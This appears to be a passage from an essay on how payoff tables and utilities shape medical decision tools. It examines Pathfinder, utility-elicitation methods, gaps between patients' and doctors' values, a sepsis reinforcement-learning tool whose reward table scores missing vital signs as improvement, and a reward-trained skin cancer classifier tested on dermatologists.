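A common unit also let the developers ask whether an improvement was worth the effort. The older version of Pathfinder assumed that, for any given disease, the features a pathologist sees under the microscope occur independently. The newer version accounted for links between the features and took about 40 more hours to build. Nathwani rated the probabilities from both versions on 53 cases without knowing which was which, and the averages were 8.0 for the older version and 8.9 for the newer one, out of 10. These ratings show an improvement, but not whether it was worth 40 hours of work.

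Heckerman and Nathwani therefore calculated how much expected utility a patient would lose by getting the program's diagnosis instead of the best one. The average loss was 340 micromorts with the older version and 16 with the newer. At $20 per micromort, the difference is worth about $6,000 per case. If the two developers' time cost $400 an hour, the extra work on the program paid for itself after three cases, or after seven if the 60 hours spent on the utilities are included.

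The averages depend on very few cases. The older version missed the best diagnosis in six of the 53 and the newer one in three, and the difference between the versions was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The "best" diagnosis also followed from Nathwani's own probabilities and utilities, so the evaluation measured how closely the program agreed with him and could not detect a utility that patients would reject.

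### An expert's values and a patient's

Nathwani's first answers differed from a typical patient's, and the developers gave three reasons. Experts like to distinguish diseases that have identical treatments because this helps research into new treatments, they are embarrassed when they get a diagnosis wrong, and they worry about being sued. Any of these could make an error look worse in the table than it is for the patient. The same pressures could affect dermatologists who write a table for skin lesions or physicians who write grading criteria for a language model.

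Heckerman asked Nathwani to ignore concerns such as embarrassment and liability and imagine that he himself had each disease. It is hard to know how well a specialist can do that. The 1988 paper suggests that a clinician might have more insight into what patients want than a pathologist does. Heckerman also noted that developers could openly include embarrassment or liability in the utilities. A hospital could then see how much of a penalty protects the doctor rather than the patient.

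In *Toward Normative Expert Systems*, the developers Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1992) had no doubt that the table should record the patient's values. They regard the pathologist as a provider of information and the patient as the person who decides. Their example is a patient with a 10% chance of Hodgkin's disease and a 90% chance of mononucleosis. Delaying treatment reduces the chance of long-term survival if the patient has Hodgkin's disease, but treatment is likely to cause sterility and raises the risk of other cancers. Someone who hopes to have children may reasonably choose differently from someone who already has them.

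Interviewing every patient would have taken too much time and money, so Pathfinder used the utilities of one "representative patient", who was in fact Nathwani. Because the utilities came from one person, the developers limited Pathfinder to showing probabilities and suggesting what to look for next. In an informal check, those suggestions were often similar when the full table, which took 60 hours to write, was replaced with a very crude one that takes a minute. The crude table gave 1 if the true disease and the stated diagnosis were both benign or both malignant, and 0 otherwise.

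### Three questions, three numbers

The magic pill is a version of the standard gamble, one of three common ways to measure a utility. All three usually place death at 0 and perfect health at 1.

In a standard gamble, people choose between living with a condition and taking a treatment that either restores perfect health or kills them. The interviewer varies the risk of death until they have no preference between the two. Someone who would accept at most a 9% risk gives the condition a utility of 0.91. In a time trade-off, people say how many years of life they would give up to be healthy for the rest. Giving up 6 years out of 60 means a utility of 0.9. With a rating scale, people mark a point on a line between death and perfect health.

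Morimoto and Fukui (2007), in *Utilities Measured by Rating Scale, Time Trade-off, and Standard Gamble*, reviewed 164 studies and found a strong tendency for the rating scale to give the lowest values and the standard gamble the highest. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Dermatology patient-derived health utility of facial angiofibroma associated with tuberous sclerosis complex*, found the same pattern when they used all three methods with 100 patients at skin clinics in Sydney. The patients valued facial angiofibromas, benign growths on the face that none of them had, and blindness for comparison. The angina figures below come from the review, and the others from Lu and colleagues.

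| Condition | Rating scale | Time trade-off | Standard gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate angina | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Moderate facial angiofibroma | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Blindness in both eyes | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

These gaps are large enough to change a tool's advice. Suppose an operation would cure moderate angina but kill 15% of patients. A tool using the rating-scale value would recommend it, because the operation's expected value of 0.85 is higher than 0.72. With the time trade-off value, the tool would still recommend it, but by a narrow margin. With the standard-gamble value of 0.90, the tool would advise against it.

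The scores differ partly because the questions measure different things. Marking a line involves no sacrifice, whereas answers to a gamble also depend on a person's attitude to risk. *Evaluation of Preference and Utility Measures for Transoral Thyroidectomy* attributes the higher gamble scores to people's dislike of risk and tendency to overestimate small percentages. *What if 0 is not equal to 0?* adds that people may accept only a small risk of death because they don't mind the condition much or because they are very afraid of dying. Two patients who feel the same about angina could therefore give it different utilities.

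The details of a single method also affect the scores. In *The time horizon matters*, Matza, Boye and colleagues (2015) asked members of the British public about osteoarthritis, and scores tended to be lower when the question covered a person's remaining life expectancy rather than ten years.

The standard gamble is the best method for filling in a payoff table, because respondents face the kind of choice that the tool will make. Morimoto and Fukui consider it the hardest method to use, and the rating scale easy but unreliable. A doctor who fills in a table with whatever numbers seem right is in effect using a rating scale. If the usual pattern holds, those numbers will be too low for conditions between death and full health, and the tool will accept too much risk to get patients out of those conditions.

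### How far doctors and patients differ

The clearest measurement of a gap between patients' and professionals' values comes from bowel cancer screening. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, asked 72 patients and 50 professionals to choose between two CT scans. The standard scan found 85% of cancers and the enhanced scan 95%, or one more cancer for every 5,000 people screened. The enhanced scan also raised more false alarms, each leading to an unnecessary colonoscopy. The researchers varied the number of false alarms to find how many it took before people preferred the standard scan.

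The median patient accepted 4,250 extra false alarms for each extra cancer detected, and the median professional accepted 1,250. For polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, the median patient accepted 22 and the median professional 6. The four-cell table with −20 for a missed case also gives a limit of 6, which puts the decision threshold at about 14%. A limit of 22 puts it at about 4%. Someone with a 10% chance of having a polyp would therefore get a colonoscopy under the patients' values but not under the professionals'.

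The size of this gap is uncertain. The 4,250 was the highest number on offer, and 27 patients and three professionals would not go back to the standard scan even at that number. Some of them may not have understood the harms, since about a third of the people who at first refused to trade changed their minds after the researchers showed them extra slides about the risks. The two groups also differed in age as well as occupation, since all the patients were 55 or older and all but one of the professionals were younger.

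By contrast, *Colorectal cancer screening preferences among physicians and individuals at average risk* reports that avoiding false alarms accounted for 32.8% of the weight in the public's choices and only 9.1% in the physicians'. Such percentages depend on what else is in the questionnaire, so they don't directly contradict Boone and colleagues. But they suggest that a developer can't correct a doctor's table by always adjusting it in the same direction.

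Patients and doctors sometimes agree on what matters most. *Artificial Intelligence in Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia* (2026) cites a survey of 192 patients and 259 physicians in which both groups cared most about the chance of going five years without the disease getting worse. A second survey it cites, of 150 patients and 150 oncologists in the United States, found distinct patterns of preference that the characteristics of the disease did not adequately explain. A doctor therefore could not have worked out these preferences from a patient's chart.

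Morimoto and Fukui found that people with a disease gave it a higher utility than healthy volunteers did, and most of those volunteers were medical staff or students. In one of the studies, breast cancer patients gave the highest values for breast cancer and healthy medical staff the lowest. A table written by healthy doctors may therefore make living with a disease look worse than patients find it.

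### Whose values should the tool use?

Birch, Creel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values* that it is ethically problematic to build a decision threshold into a diagnostic tool, because patients differ in how they feel about false alarms and missed cases. They say clinicians need to find out what each patient values. The developers of Pathfinder had reached much the same view thirty years earlier. Evidence gathered since Pathfinder supports the factual basis of this view, showing that patients' preferences vary and that doctors' own values are an unreliable guide to them.

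There is still a case for a fixed standard. Participants in Boone's study heard that a colonoscopy perforates the bowel in one person in 500. At that rate, a screening programme that adopted the median patient's threshold of 4,250 unnecessary colonoscopies per extra cancer found would cause eight or nine perforations in healthy people for each of those cancers, and finding a cancer early does not always cure it. The programme would also use up appointments that other patients need. A professional body can weigh such effects across everyone, and a common threshold means two people with identical scans get the same advice.

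Health economists have a related argument for using the general public's values. Lu and colleagues explain that patients get used to a condition, so their answers may understate a treatment's benefit, and that public values suit decisions about a limited budget. This is an argument against relying on patients with the condition, but it gives doctors no special authority. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* makes a similar point about allocating scarce ventilators, which means weighing length of survival against quality of life and past injustice. The paper presents AI as an opportunity to state such values openly instead of leaving them to medical professionals.

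Whose values a payoff table should record seems to depend on who bears the consequences. When the benefits and harms fall mainly on one patient, as in the choice between treating possible Hodgkin's disease now and waiting, that patient's values should decide. When a threshold governs a whole screening programme, the public's values should count too, and doctors can contribute knowledge of what each outcome is like.

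Recent proposals try to make a tool's values visible even where nobody can tailor them. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* describes a label called Values In the Model. Testers would give a clinical AI a set of cases in which the right answer depends on values, and the label would report whose choices the AI's answers tend to match. The answers might match the choices of most insurers but not those of most patients, for example. The label would help a hospital choose between products, but an individual patient may still disagree with most patients.

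A tool is easiest to tailor to a patient when it reports a probability. The doctor can then ask how many unnecessary colonoscopies the patient would accept to find one polyp, and work out the threshold from the answer. *Practical applications of methods to incorporate patient preferences into medical decision models* (2025) warns that utilities express preferences clearly but can oversimplify them, so the doctor should discuss the answer with the patient rather than rely on it alone. A treatment tool trained by reinforcement learning is much harder to adapt, because a patient who disagrees with its payoff table would generally need a policy trained on a different one.

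## A published table read line by line: ten patient states in a sepsis tool

Tsoukalas and colleagues' antibiotic tool was easier to adapt than most treatment tools because users could change the values of the patient states on screen and have the software calculate a new policy. The paper also includes the whole payoff table and how often patients were in each state, so readers can check the numbers against one another.

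The tool is for sepsis, in which the immune response to an infection damages the patient's own organs. The researchers used the records of 1,492 adults hospitalised at the University of California, Davis, in 2010. All had met at least two of the four criteria for systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS): a fast heart rate, rapid breathing, an abnormal temperature and an abnormal white blood cell count. About a quarter died. The records contained 4,200 transitions, or steps from one state to the next, fewer than three per patient.

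At each step the tool recommends one of 32 antibiotic options. The first 31 cover the five antibiotics that doctors used most, alone or in any combination, and the last stands for all other antibiotics. By this count, giving no antibiotic is not an option, so the tool could apparently never advise a doctor to stop antibiotics.

### Working with a hidden state

The tool has only clues to the patient's state, so it uses a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, however the patient got there. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, because two patients who reach the same state by different routes may need very different treatment.

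The clues are temperature, breathing rate, white blood cell count, two measures of blood pressure and the result of a blood culture, which shows whether bacteria are growing in the blood. The researchers divided each of the first five into five ranges and recorded the culture as positive or negative, which gives 6,250 possible combinations.

From these clues the software calculates a belief, which is a probability for each state. It updates the belief in two stages:

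1. It predicts the next state from the current belief and the chosen drug.
2. It multiplies each predicted probability by the chance of seeing the new measurements in that state, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software predicts a 75% chance of SIRS and a 25% chance of sepsis after a dose of antibiotics. The patient then develops a high fever, which occurs in 20% of patients with SIRS and 40% of those with sepsis. Multiplying each prediction by its fever rate gives 0.15 and 0.10, so the updated probabilities are 60% for SIRS and 40% for sepsis. For the prediction, the tool counted how often each drug preceded each state in the records. For the update, it counted how often each combination of measurements occurred in each state.

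The tool turns beliefs into a policy using the method described in *Perseus* (Spaan and Vlassis, 2011). Finding the best action for every possible belief would take far too much computing, so the method simulates random sequences of actions, collects the beliefs that come up, and repeatedly improves its estimate of the highest total reward obtainable from each.

The reward for a belief is the average of the payoff table's state values, weighted by the probability of each state. For the patient with the fever, the physicians' values for SIRS and sepsis give 0.6 × (−50) + 0.4 × (−40,000) = −16,030.

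### The ten values

According to Tsoukalas and colleagues, physicians provided the values "empirically", based on the severity of each state. The table below lists each state's value, definition and share of the 4,200 transitions.

| State | Definition | Value | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | None given | +100,000 | None listed |
| No SIRS | SIRS criteria not met | +50,000 | 1,300 (31%) |
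| PS | No infection, vital signs missing | +5,000 | 1,929 (46%) |
| SIRS | SIRS criteria met | −50 | 294 (7%) |
| Bacteremia | Infection without SIRS | −10,000 | 157 (4%) |
| BPS | Infection, vital signs missing | −12,500 | 323 (8%) |
| PSS | Infection and low blood pressure, other vital signs missing | −15,000 | 139 (3%) |
| Sepsis | Infection with SIRS | −40,000 | 41 (1%) |
| Septic shock | Sepsis with low blood pressure | −60,000 | 17 (0.4%) |
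| Death | None needed | −100,000 | None listed |

The paper's diagram of the model has two final states, "Death" and "Dismissal", but the list of values has no entry for dismissal, so "Healthy" probably means leaving hospital alive. If so, a patient who goes home weak and confused scores the same 100,000 points as one who has fully recovered.

The table also has no entry for organ failure, because the records lacked the necessary information. A patient with sepsis whose kidneys fail but whose blood pressure does not drop therefore stays at −40,000. The tool loses no points for a drug's side effects unless the patient moves to a worse state, although Tsoukalas and colleagues mention that vancomycin, one of the five drugs, can damage the kidneys and hearing. An earlier system for choosing antibiotics did count such harms. *Development Process of a Clinical Decision Support System for Empiric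 Antibiotic Therapies* describes how Paul and colleagues, who developed it, weighed benefits such as a shorter hospital stay against harms such as adverse events.

If the numbers are read as utilities, sepsis, at −40,000, is as good as a gamble with a 30% chance of health and a 70% chance of death. That is strange, because the paper gives short-term mortality as 28% to 50% even for *severe* sepsis, which is a worse condition. SIRS, at −50, is almost exactly as good as an even chance of health or death, although a fast pulse and a slight fever are enough to meet the criteria.

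### What missing vital signs are worth

Three of the ten states, PS, BPS and PSS, apply when the vital signs needed to check for SIRS are missing from the records. Together they account for 57% of the transitions.

The paper calls PS, the most common state, "probable SIRS" in the definitions and "probable sepsis" in the list of values. The difference matters because a physician asked to value "probable sepsis" would picture someone sicker than a patient with SIRS. The value of +5,000 fits "probable SIRS" better, since a patient who only probably has SIRS may turn out not to have it.

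The definitions allow a stricter check. A patient's condition does not change when a nurse writes down a temperature. The value of a state with missing vital signs should therefore be an average of the states that the patient might turn out to be in, weighted by their probabilities. An infected patient without vital signs would move to bacteremia (−10,000) if a check found no SIRS and to sepsis (−40,000) if it did. If q is the chance of SIRS, the physicians' −12,500 is the right average when:

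−10,000 − 30,000 × q = −12,500

This gives q = 8.3%. If the chance of SIRS is higher than that, the patient scores better with the vital signs missing than they would on average once somebody had measured them. The same calculation for all three states gives:

| State | Value if SIRS is absent | Value if SIRS is present | Value with vital signs missing | Chance of SIRS that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
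| PS | +50,000 | −50 | +5,000 | 90% |
| BPS | −10,000 | −40,000 | −12,500 | 8% |
| PSS | −10,000 | −60,000 | −15,000 | 10% |

The values therefore make sense only if unmeasured patients very probably have SIRS when they have no infection and very probably don't when they have one. That is hard to believe, since infection is a common cause of SIRS. In the tool's own records, among transitions with vital signs, SIRS was present in 18% of those without infection and 21% of those with infection but not shock. At those rates, the average value would be about +40,800 for an uninfected patient and about −16,200 for an infected one, so the table's +5,000 is much too low and its −12,500 is too high.

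The table scores missing data as improvement for patients with SIRS, sepsis or septic shock. If a patient with SIRS stays the same but nobody records the next set of vital signs, the score rises from −50 to +5,000. It rises by 27,500 points for a patient with sepsis, and by 45,000 for one in septic shock if a low blood pressure is still on record. For a patient with bacteremia, it falls by 2,500 points.

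The tool chose only antibiotics, so it could not raise its score by advising doctors to stop taking temperatures. But it could favour drugs that happen to precede missing data. Suppose that 100 patients with sepsis receive drug A and 100 receive drug B, and that none of them gets better or worse. Staff record every vital sign after drug A, so the average value of the next state is −40,000. After drug B, vital signs are missing for 30 patients, perhaps because doctors often give it just before moving a patient to a quieter ward. Those patients' next state is valued at −12,500, so the average is 0.7 × (−40,000) + 0.3 × (−12,500) = −31,750. Drug B scores 8,250 points higher even though it helped patients no more than drug A. The paper doesn't report how often each drug preceded missing data, so readers can't tell whether this affected the recommendations.

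This possibility is more serious because gaps in hospital records are rarely random. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 laboratory tests, a doctor's order alone was associated with the patient's chance of survival. For 118 of the 174 tests in a further comparison, the timing of the orders predicted survival more accurately than the results did.

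Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data*, found something similar among 23,426 intensive-care patients. A model given only how often staff took each measurement, and none of the results, predicted deaths with a score of 0.76, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The frequencies also differed by race. After adjustment for severity of illness and other characteristics, staff took White patients' temperatures an average of 11.7 times in the first 24 hours and Black patients' temperatures 9.65 times. A table that gives points for missing vital signs could give equally ill patients different scores because staff monitored some of them less often.

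These findings also partly support the physicians' numbers. Staff tend to watch the sickest patients most closely, and Liang, Pan and Xiong (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness*, report that heavier monitoring goes with higher mortality in intensive care. An infected patient with no recorded vital signs may be less likely than others to have SIRS, and −12,500 could reflect that. But a developer can estimate that probability from records. Putting it in the payoff table mixes it with value judgements, and it will stay the same there even if the hospital changes its monitoring.

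A partially observable model already has a better way to handle missing vital signs. The software can leave its belief spread over the real states, and the average value follows automatically. It can also treat a missing measurement as evidence about the patient's state. The 2015 tool had no way to record a missing measurement as evidence, since each measurement had to fall into one of five ranges. Liang and colleagues' sepsis system uses the time since each measurement and the frequency of measurements to estimate how ill a patient is, but its reward does not depend on either.

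### Adding up the steps

Adding up the values over time can also have unintended effects. Tsoukalas and colleagues define the best policy as the one with the highest expected total of discounted rewards, so a patient's score depends on every state the patient passes through. They describe death as an absorbing state, one that a patient never leaves, but don't explain whether the tool subtracts 100,000 points for it once or at every later step.

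If the tool subtracts the points once for each step and does not discount them, a patient loses 120,000 points for two steps in septic shock, which is more than for death. The loss is the same for three steps in sepsis. A patient who spends one step in septic shock and then dies scores −160,000. A patient who spends five steps in septic shock and then goes home healthy scores −300,000 + 100,000 = −200,000, so the tool would rank this recovery below the death.

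This is an inference from the printed values, and no one has shown that it affected the tool's advice. Tsoukalas and colleagues give no discount factor in their main text and say only that they ran Perseus with its default settings. Two steps in septic shock lose more points than an immediate death if the factor is above two thirds, and Spaan and Vlassis note that developers usually choose one close to 1. But if the tool subtracted 100,000 points at every step after death, the total loss would be 2 million at a discount factor of 0.95, and death would be by far the worst outcome.

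The records also limit this problem. The 17 transitions listed for septic shock come from 17 different patients, so hardly anyone can have spent two consecutive recorded steps in that state. The problem would grow if a hospital used the same table with hourly measurements.

How often staff take measurements could also affect the score. Perseus assumes steps of equal length, but the sepsis tool updates whenever new information arrives. If each update counts as a step, a patient in septic shock for six hours loses 120,000 points with two updates and 360,000 with six, so closer monitoring would make the same illness look worse. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulated sepsis task that avoids this by adding up the reward over elapsed time, so the length of an interval counts as well as the patient's condition.

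### What the 49% measured

To test the tool, Tsoukalas and colleagues repeatedly calculated a policy from four fifths of the data and compared it with what doctors had done in the remaining fifth. They reported these results:

| Next state | Doctors' choice agreed with the tool | Doctors' choice did not agree |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 49% | 37% |
| Same | 25% | 35% |
| Worse | 26% | 28% |

In the paper's statistical test, the differences in the first two rows were much too large to be chance, but the difference in the last row was not significant. Patients whose treatment agreed with the tool improved more often and stayed the same less often, but they got worse about as often as the others. The 49% is the share of single steps that led to a better state, but the paper's abstract describes it as "a favorable patient outcome", which a reader could easily take to mean recovery or survival.

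The result therefore depends heavily on what "better" means. The paper does not define it separately, but it lists the physicians' values "from best to worse", so the evaluation very likely used the same order. If so, a patient with sepsis whose vital signs go missing counts as having improved, while a patient without SIRS whose vital signs go missing counts as having deteriorated, because the value falls from 50,000 to 5,000. These errors work in opposite directions, and their net effect on the 12-point difference is unknown, but it could be large because 57% of the transitions are listed under states with missing vital signs.

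Because the evaluation ranks states in the same order as the reward, it also could not reveal a mistake in the table. If the physicians had ranked two states the wrong way round, the tool would have favoured drugs that led to the worse one, and the evaluation would have counted the result as a success. A comparison of death rates would have depended less on the table, but the main results don't include one. The researchers could also have repeated their comparison using only transitions between states with recorded vital signs.

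The test for agreement was also loose. A doctor's choice counted as following the policy if the patient received at least one of the recommended antibiotics. For infected patients without vital signs, the tool recommends vancomycin, cefepime and ceftriaxone together, and 28 of the 31 possible combinations of the five drugs contain at least one of those three. When the tool recommends ceftriaxone alone, 16 combinations count as agreement, including all five drugs at once. The 49% therefore describes treatments that share at least one drug with the recommendation, and the result for patients who received exactly the recommended drugs could be higher or lower.

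Even with a stricter test, the comparison would not show that the drugs caused the improvement. Doctors chose the treatments and gave stronger combinations to sicker patients, who were more likely to get worse anyway. Tsoukalas and colleagues make this point when they explain their list of recommended drugs. For a patient known to be in septic shock, the tool recommends ceftriaxone alone. For a patient in PS, with no infection found and no vital signs, it recommends metronidazole, ceftriaxone and meropenem, which the paper describes as an "ultra-broad spectrum" antibiotic. A doctor would expect the patient in shock to get the heavier treatment.

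Correcting the payoff table would probably not be enough to fix that advice. The tool had only 17 transitions for septic shock and 32 possible actions, or about one example for every two treatments, and many treatments may have had none. The published results don't show whether the strange recommendations for the sickest patients came from scarce data, from doctors' habit of giving these patients strong drugs, from the payoff values, or from all three.

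The paper calls the tool robust, but the tests it describes in detail varied the amount of training data. The recommendations stayed mostly consistent, mainly because the combinations overlapped heavily. A more relevant test of the table would have changed the physicians' values one at a time, for example PS from +5,000 to +40,000, and counted how many recommendations changed.

### Editable values and later tools

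Users of the tool could have run that test with the on-screen editor. The editor shows the values to the people who rely on the advice, and a doctor could change them for a patient who fears long illness more than death.

But a doctor can correct a number only if its meaning is clear. Someone who took PS to mean "probable sepsis" might sensibly lower its value from +5,000 to −30,000. Since PS means that no infection has been found and vital signs are missing, the tool would then treat almost half of all recorded steps as nearly as bad as confirmed sepsis. If doctors can edit the numbers freely, two patients in the same condition could also get different advice because their doctors entered different values. A hospital would need to record the values used for each recommendation to explain the difference.

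The tool seems to have remained a research project. The laboratory's own page, UC Davis' *Predictive analytics for clinical decision support*, mentions seed funding and lists the 2015 paper and one from 2014, but no later version. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) briefly criticises the tool, along with other medical models, for restricting observations or actions to a fixed list and oversimplifying how patients' conditions change. The criticism does not address the physicians' values.

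Several later sepsis systems score measurements instead of named states. In *medDreamer* (2025), clinicians still set the weights, but the weights apply to changes in lactate and in the SOFA score, a standard summary of how badly a patient's organs are failing. Survival counts separately at the end. This avoids ambiguous labels such as PS, but developers must still decide how to handle missing laboratory results.

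Liang and colleagues reward only the outcome, with 1 point for survival and −1 for death in hospital. The AI Clinician, a well-known sepsis system from 2018, also based its reward on survival, measured at 90 days. Riachi and colleagues consider such two-valued rewards simpler and less prone to misspecification than rewards based on the SOFA score. However, giving a single reward at the end of a case slows learning and makes estimates of how well the policy would work less reliable.

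## A table tested on dermatologists: skin cancer diagnosis

Tsoukalas and colleagues could only compare their tool's advice with old hospital records. Barata and colleagues tested their skin cancer tool on 89 dermatologists, who diagnosed images first without its help and then with it. They also compared the payoff table with a much simpler way of using doctors' values, which can help show whether the table needed reinforcement learning.

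### Adding the table to a trained classifier

The researchers first trained an ordinary image classifier on 10,015 images to give a probability for each of seven diagnoses: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, a precancerous condition called actinic keratosis, and four benign conditions, of which moles are the most common. Melanoma is less common than other skin cancers but kills the most people.

Three dermatologists who co-wrote the study then agreed on a payoff table for the seven diagnoses. The penalties in its 49 cells depend on the type of cancer, because the researchers thought that missing a melanoma should lose more points than missing another skin cancer. The article shows the values in a figure but doesn't explain how the dermatologists arrived at them.

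The table supplied the rewards for training a second, much smaller network. This network took the classifier's seven probabilities and the numerical features the classifier had extracted from the image, and learned to predict the reward for choosing each diagnosis. These predictions are called Q-values, and the model chooses the diagnosis with the highest one.

Barata and colleagues tested both models on 1,511 new images:

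| | Ordinary model | Reward-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas identified, of 171 | 105 (61.4%) | 136 (79.5%) |
| Basal cell carcinomas identified, of 93 | 74 (79.6%) | 81 (87.1%) |
| Average accuracy | 77.8% | 79.2% |
| Errors on all 1,511 images | 298 | 333 |

The last two rows seem to contradict each other, probably because "average accuracy" is the mean of the seven success rates, so 35 vascular lesions count as much as 908 moles. The reward-trained model identified 38 more cancers but made 35 more errors overall, so it must have made 73 more errors on the other five diagnoses. That may well be a good trade, and it is the kind the payoff table was meant to produce. But the article's statement that accuracy was maintained holds only if the seven diagnoses are weighted equally.

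It is harder to tell how much the doctors' particular numbers contributed. Barata and colleagues mention that changing the table made little difference or gave worse results. This is reassuring for anyone worried about a slightly wrong value, but it also means that much of the improvement may have come from training a second network. A useful control would have been the same network trained with equal rewards for all correct answers and equal penalties for all errors.

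### What the dermatologists did with it

The dermatologists completed 613 online tests of ten images each between November 2022 and February 2023. For every image they gave a diagnosis and chose whether to dismiss the lesion, monitor it, treat it locally or cut it out. They then saw the seven probabilities from one of the two models and answered again.

| | No AI | Ordinary model | Reward-trained model |
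|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 68.0% | 75.3% | 79.9% |
| Melanomas identified | 62.4% | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Best management chosen | 57.4% | 61.7% | 65.3% |
| Best management chosen for melanomas | 70.1% | 73.4% | 86.4% |

With either kind of help, the dermatologists identified a larger share of melanomas than the model did alone on the full test set, so they didn't simply copy the models.

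The dermatologists always answered without help first, so some of the 12-point rise in correct diagnoses could come from looking at the image a second time. That effect would apply to both models, so comparing them with each other is more informative than comparing them with no AI.

The mix of images favoured the reward-trained model. Each batch of ten contained two melanomas, three moles and one example of every other diagnosis, so melanomas made up 20% of the images, compared with 11% of the full test set. The dermatologists' melanoma score was 14.5 points higher with the reward-trained model than with the ordinary one. Because melanomas made up a fifth of the images, that gain accounts for about 2.9 points of the 4.6-point difference in correct diagnoses. In a clinic where almost every lesion is a harmless mole, the overall difference could disappear or reverse, although diagnosing more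 melanomas correctly would still matter.

The scoring of management decisions also contained a value judgement. The best choice was always removal for the two cancers, local treatment for actinic keratosis and dismissal for the benign conditions. A dermatologist who chose to monitor a doubtful mole therefore got no credit, although monitoring is a normal precaution. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes following suspicious moles over three months as widely accepted practice.

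The 12-point gain in the 2023 study is not in itself evidence for payoff tables, because ordinary probabilities have helped doctors by similar amounts in other studies. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* describes an earlier experiment by Tschandl and colleagues on the same test set, with 302 dermatologists, trainees and general practitioners. Seeing an ordinary model's probabilities raised their accuracy from 63.6% to 77%. Those participants started from a lower accuracy, so we can't tell from the two studies which model is better.

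### Rewards against thresholds

Barata and colleagues also tested a method that needs no second network. They asked experienced dermatologists to write payoff tables and, separately, to give the probabilities of disease at which they would act. Ten answered in full. The researchers applied these thresholds to the ordinary model's probabilities and compared the results with those of reward-trained models. They also included a "naive" method that picks the best management for the diagnosis with the highest predicted probability.

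In the simplest test, the only choices were to remove a lesion or dismiss it. The naive method removed 78.2% of malignant lesions, a group that here included actinic keratosis. Thresholds raised this to 88.9% and rewards to 88.0%. For melanomas alone, the naive method removed 68.4%, thresholds 85.4% and rewards 82.5%, and the difference between thresholds and rewards was not statistically significant.

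Decision theory predicts this near tie, because a table with two options reduces to a single threshold. The researchers could also have calculated the threshold implied by each expert's table and compared it with the one the expert had stated. A large difference would have shown that the expert had misjudged either the table or the stated threshold.

The second test added local treatment, which is best for actinic keratosis but inadequate for melanoma. Of the 307 malignant lesions, the naive method mismanaged 21.8% (about 67), the reward-trained model 13.4% (about 41) and the thresholds 5.2% (about 16).

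The threshold method first checked for melanoma, the most dangerous disease, and recommended removal if its probability was above the removal threshold. Otherwise it checked the total probability of malignancy, and then the probabilities of basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis. Doctors can easily follow and criticise this order. However, a method can mismanage fewer cancers by treating more harmless lesions, so the 5.2% doesn't by itself prove that the thresholds gave better care overall.

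Part of the difference may come from how the researchers combined the experts' answers. They used the median of the ten thresholds and the median of the ten values for each cell. Suppose that three doctors give these values for finding a cancer and for removing a harmless lesion:

| | Gain from finding a cancer | Loss from a needless removal | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 10 | 1 | 9.1% |
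| Doctor B | 20 | 5 | 20% |
| Doctor C | 100 | 4 | 3.8% |
| Median of each column | 20 | 4 | 9.1% |

The median gain and median loss give a threshold of 4/24, or 16.7%, but the median of the individual thresholds is 9.1%. A table of medians can therefore be less cautious than most of the doctors who contributed to it. The published results don't show that this happened in the skin study, but the two methods could have used different values.

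### Patients with many moles

The third test concerned people whose many moles put them at high risk of melanoma. The data covered 7,375 lesions from 524 patients in Vienna, including 55 melanomas, all at a very early stage. These melanomas often grow slowly and look like moles, so the experts set only a moderate penalty for monitoring one instead of removing it.

| Method | Melanomas removed, of 55 | Patients with more than three benign lesions removed |
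|---|---|---|
| Naive | 5 | 2 |
| Median thresholds | 14 | 13 |
| Lowest thresholds any expert gave | 27 | 98 |
| Reward-trained model | 34 | 23 |

The reward-trained model recommended removing the most melanomas, and far fewer patients would have lost several harmless moles than with the lowest thresholds. It recommended monitoring another 11 melanomas and dismissing the remaining ten.

The drawback is that the model would have monitored 3,045 benign lesions, or 41.6% of them. This is almost six per patient, and 277 for every melanoma it monitored. Barata and colleagues say this matches how expert clinicians look after such patients. A clinic would need enough appointments and cameras to monitor this many lesions, but the table can't account for a full waiting list because it has only one value for each combination of action and diagnosis.

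The comparison also favoured the reward-trained model in two ways unrelated to rewards. The model learned from other patients in the same Vienna dataset, while the thresholds relied on a classifier trained on the original public images. It could also compare each lesion with the patient's other lesions, because the researchers divided each lesion's features by that patient's average. This helps because a mole that looks suspicious on one person may be typical of another. A classifier with the same training data and the same information about the patient's other lesions might have done as well with thresholds.

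### When a table needs reinforcement learning

Unlike a sepsis treatment, which changes what happens next, calling a lesion a melanoma has no effect on the next image.

Lin, Chen and Qi (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Imbalanced Classification*, describe this kind of training as a guessing game. The system sees an example, guesses its class, receives a reward and moves on to the next example in a shuffled list. The Q-value of a guess is its expected reward plus the discounted rewards expected from later guesses. If the list continues in the same way whatever the system guesses, those later rewards are the same for every guess, so they cancel out when the system compares guesses.

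Only the expected payoff of each diagnosis remains, and a developer can calculate that directly by multiplying the classifier's probabilities by the values in the table. Barata and colleagues found that the number of images in each training episode had only a marginal effect, which fits this reasoning.

Lin and colleagues' own game prevents the cancellation with an extra rule that ends an episode as soon as the system misclassifies an example from the rare class. The system then also loses the rewards it could have earned later. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-class Imbalanced Training* (2022) extends the same rule to more than two classes.

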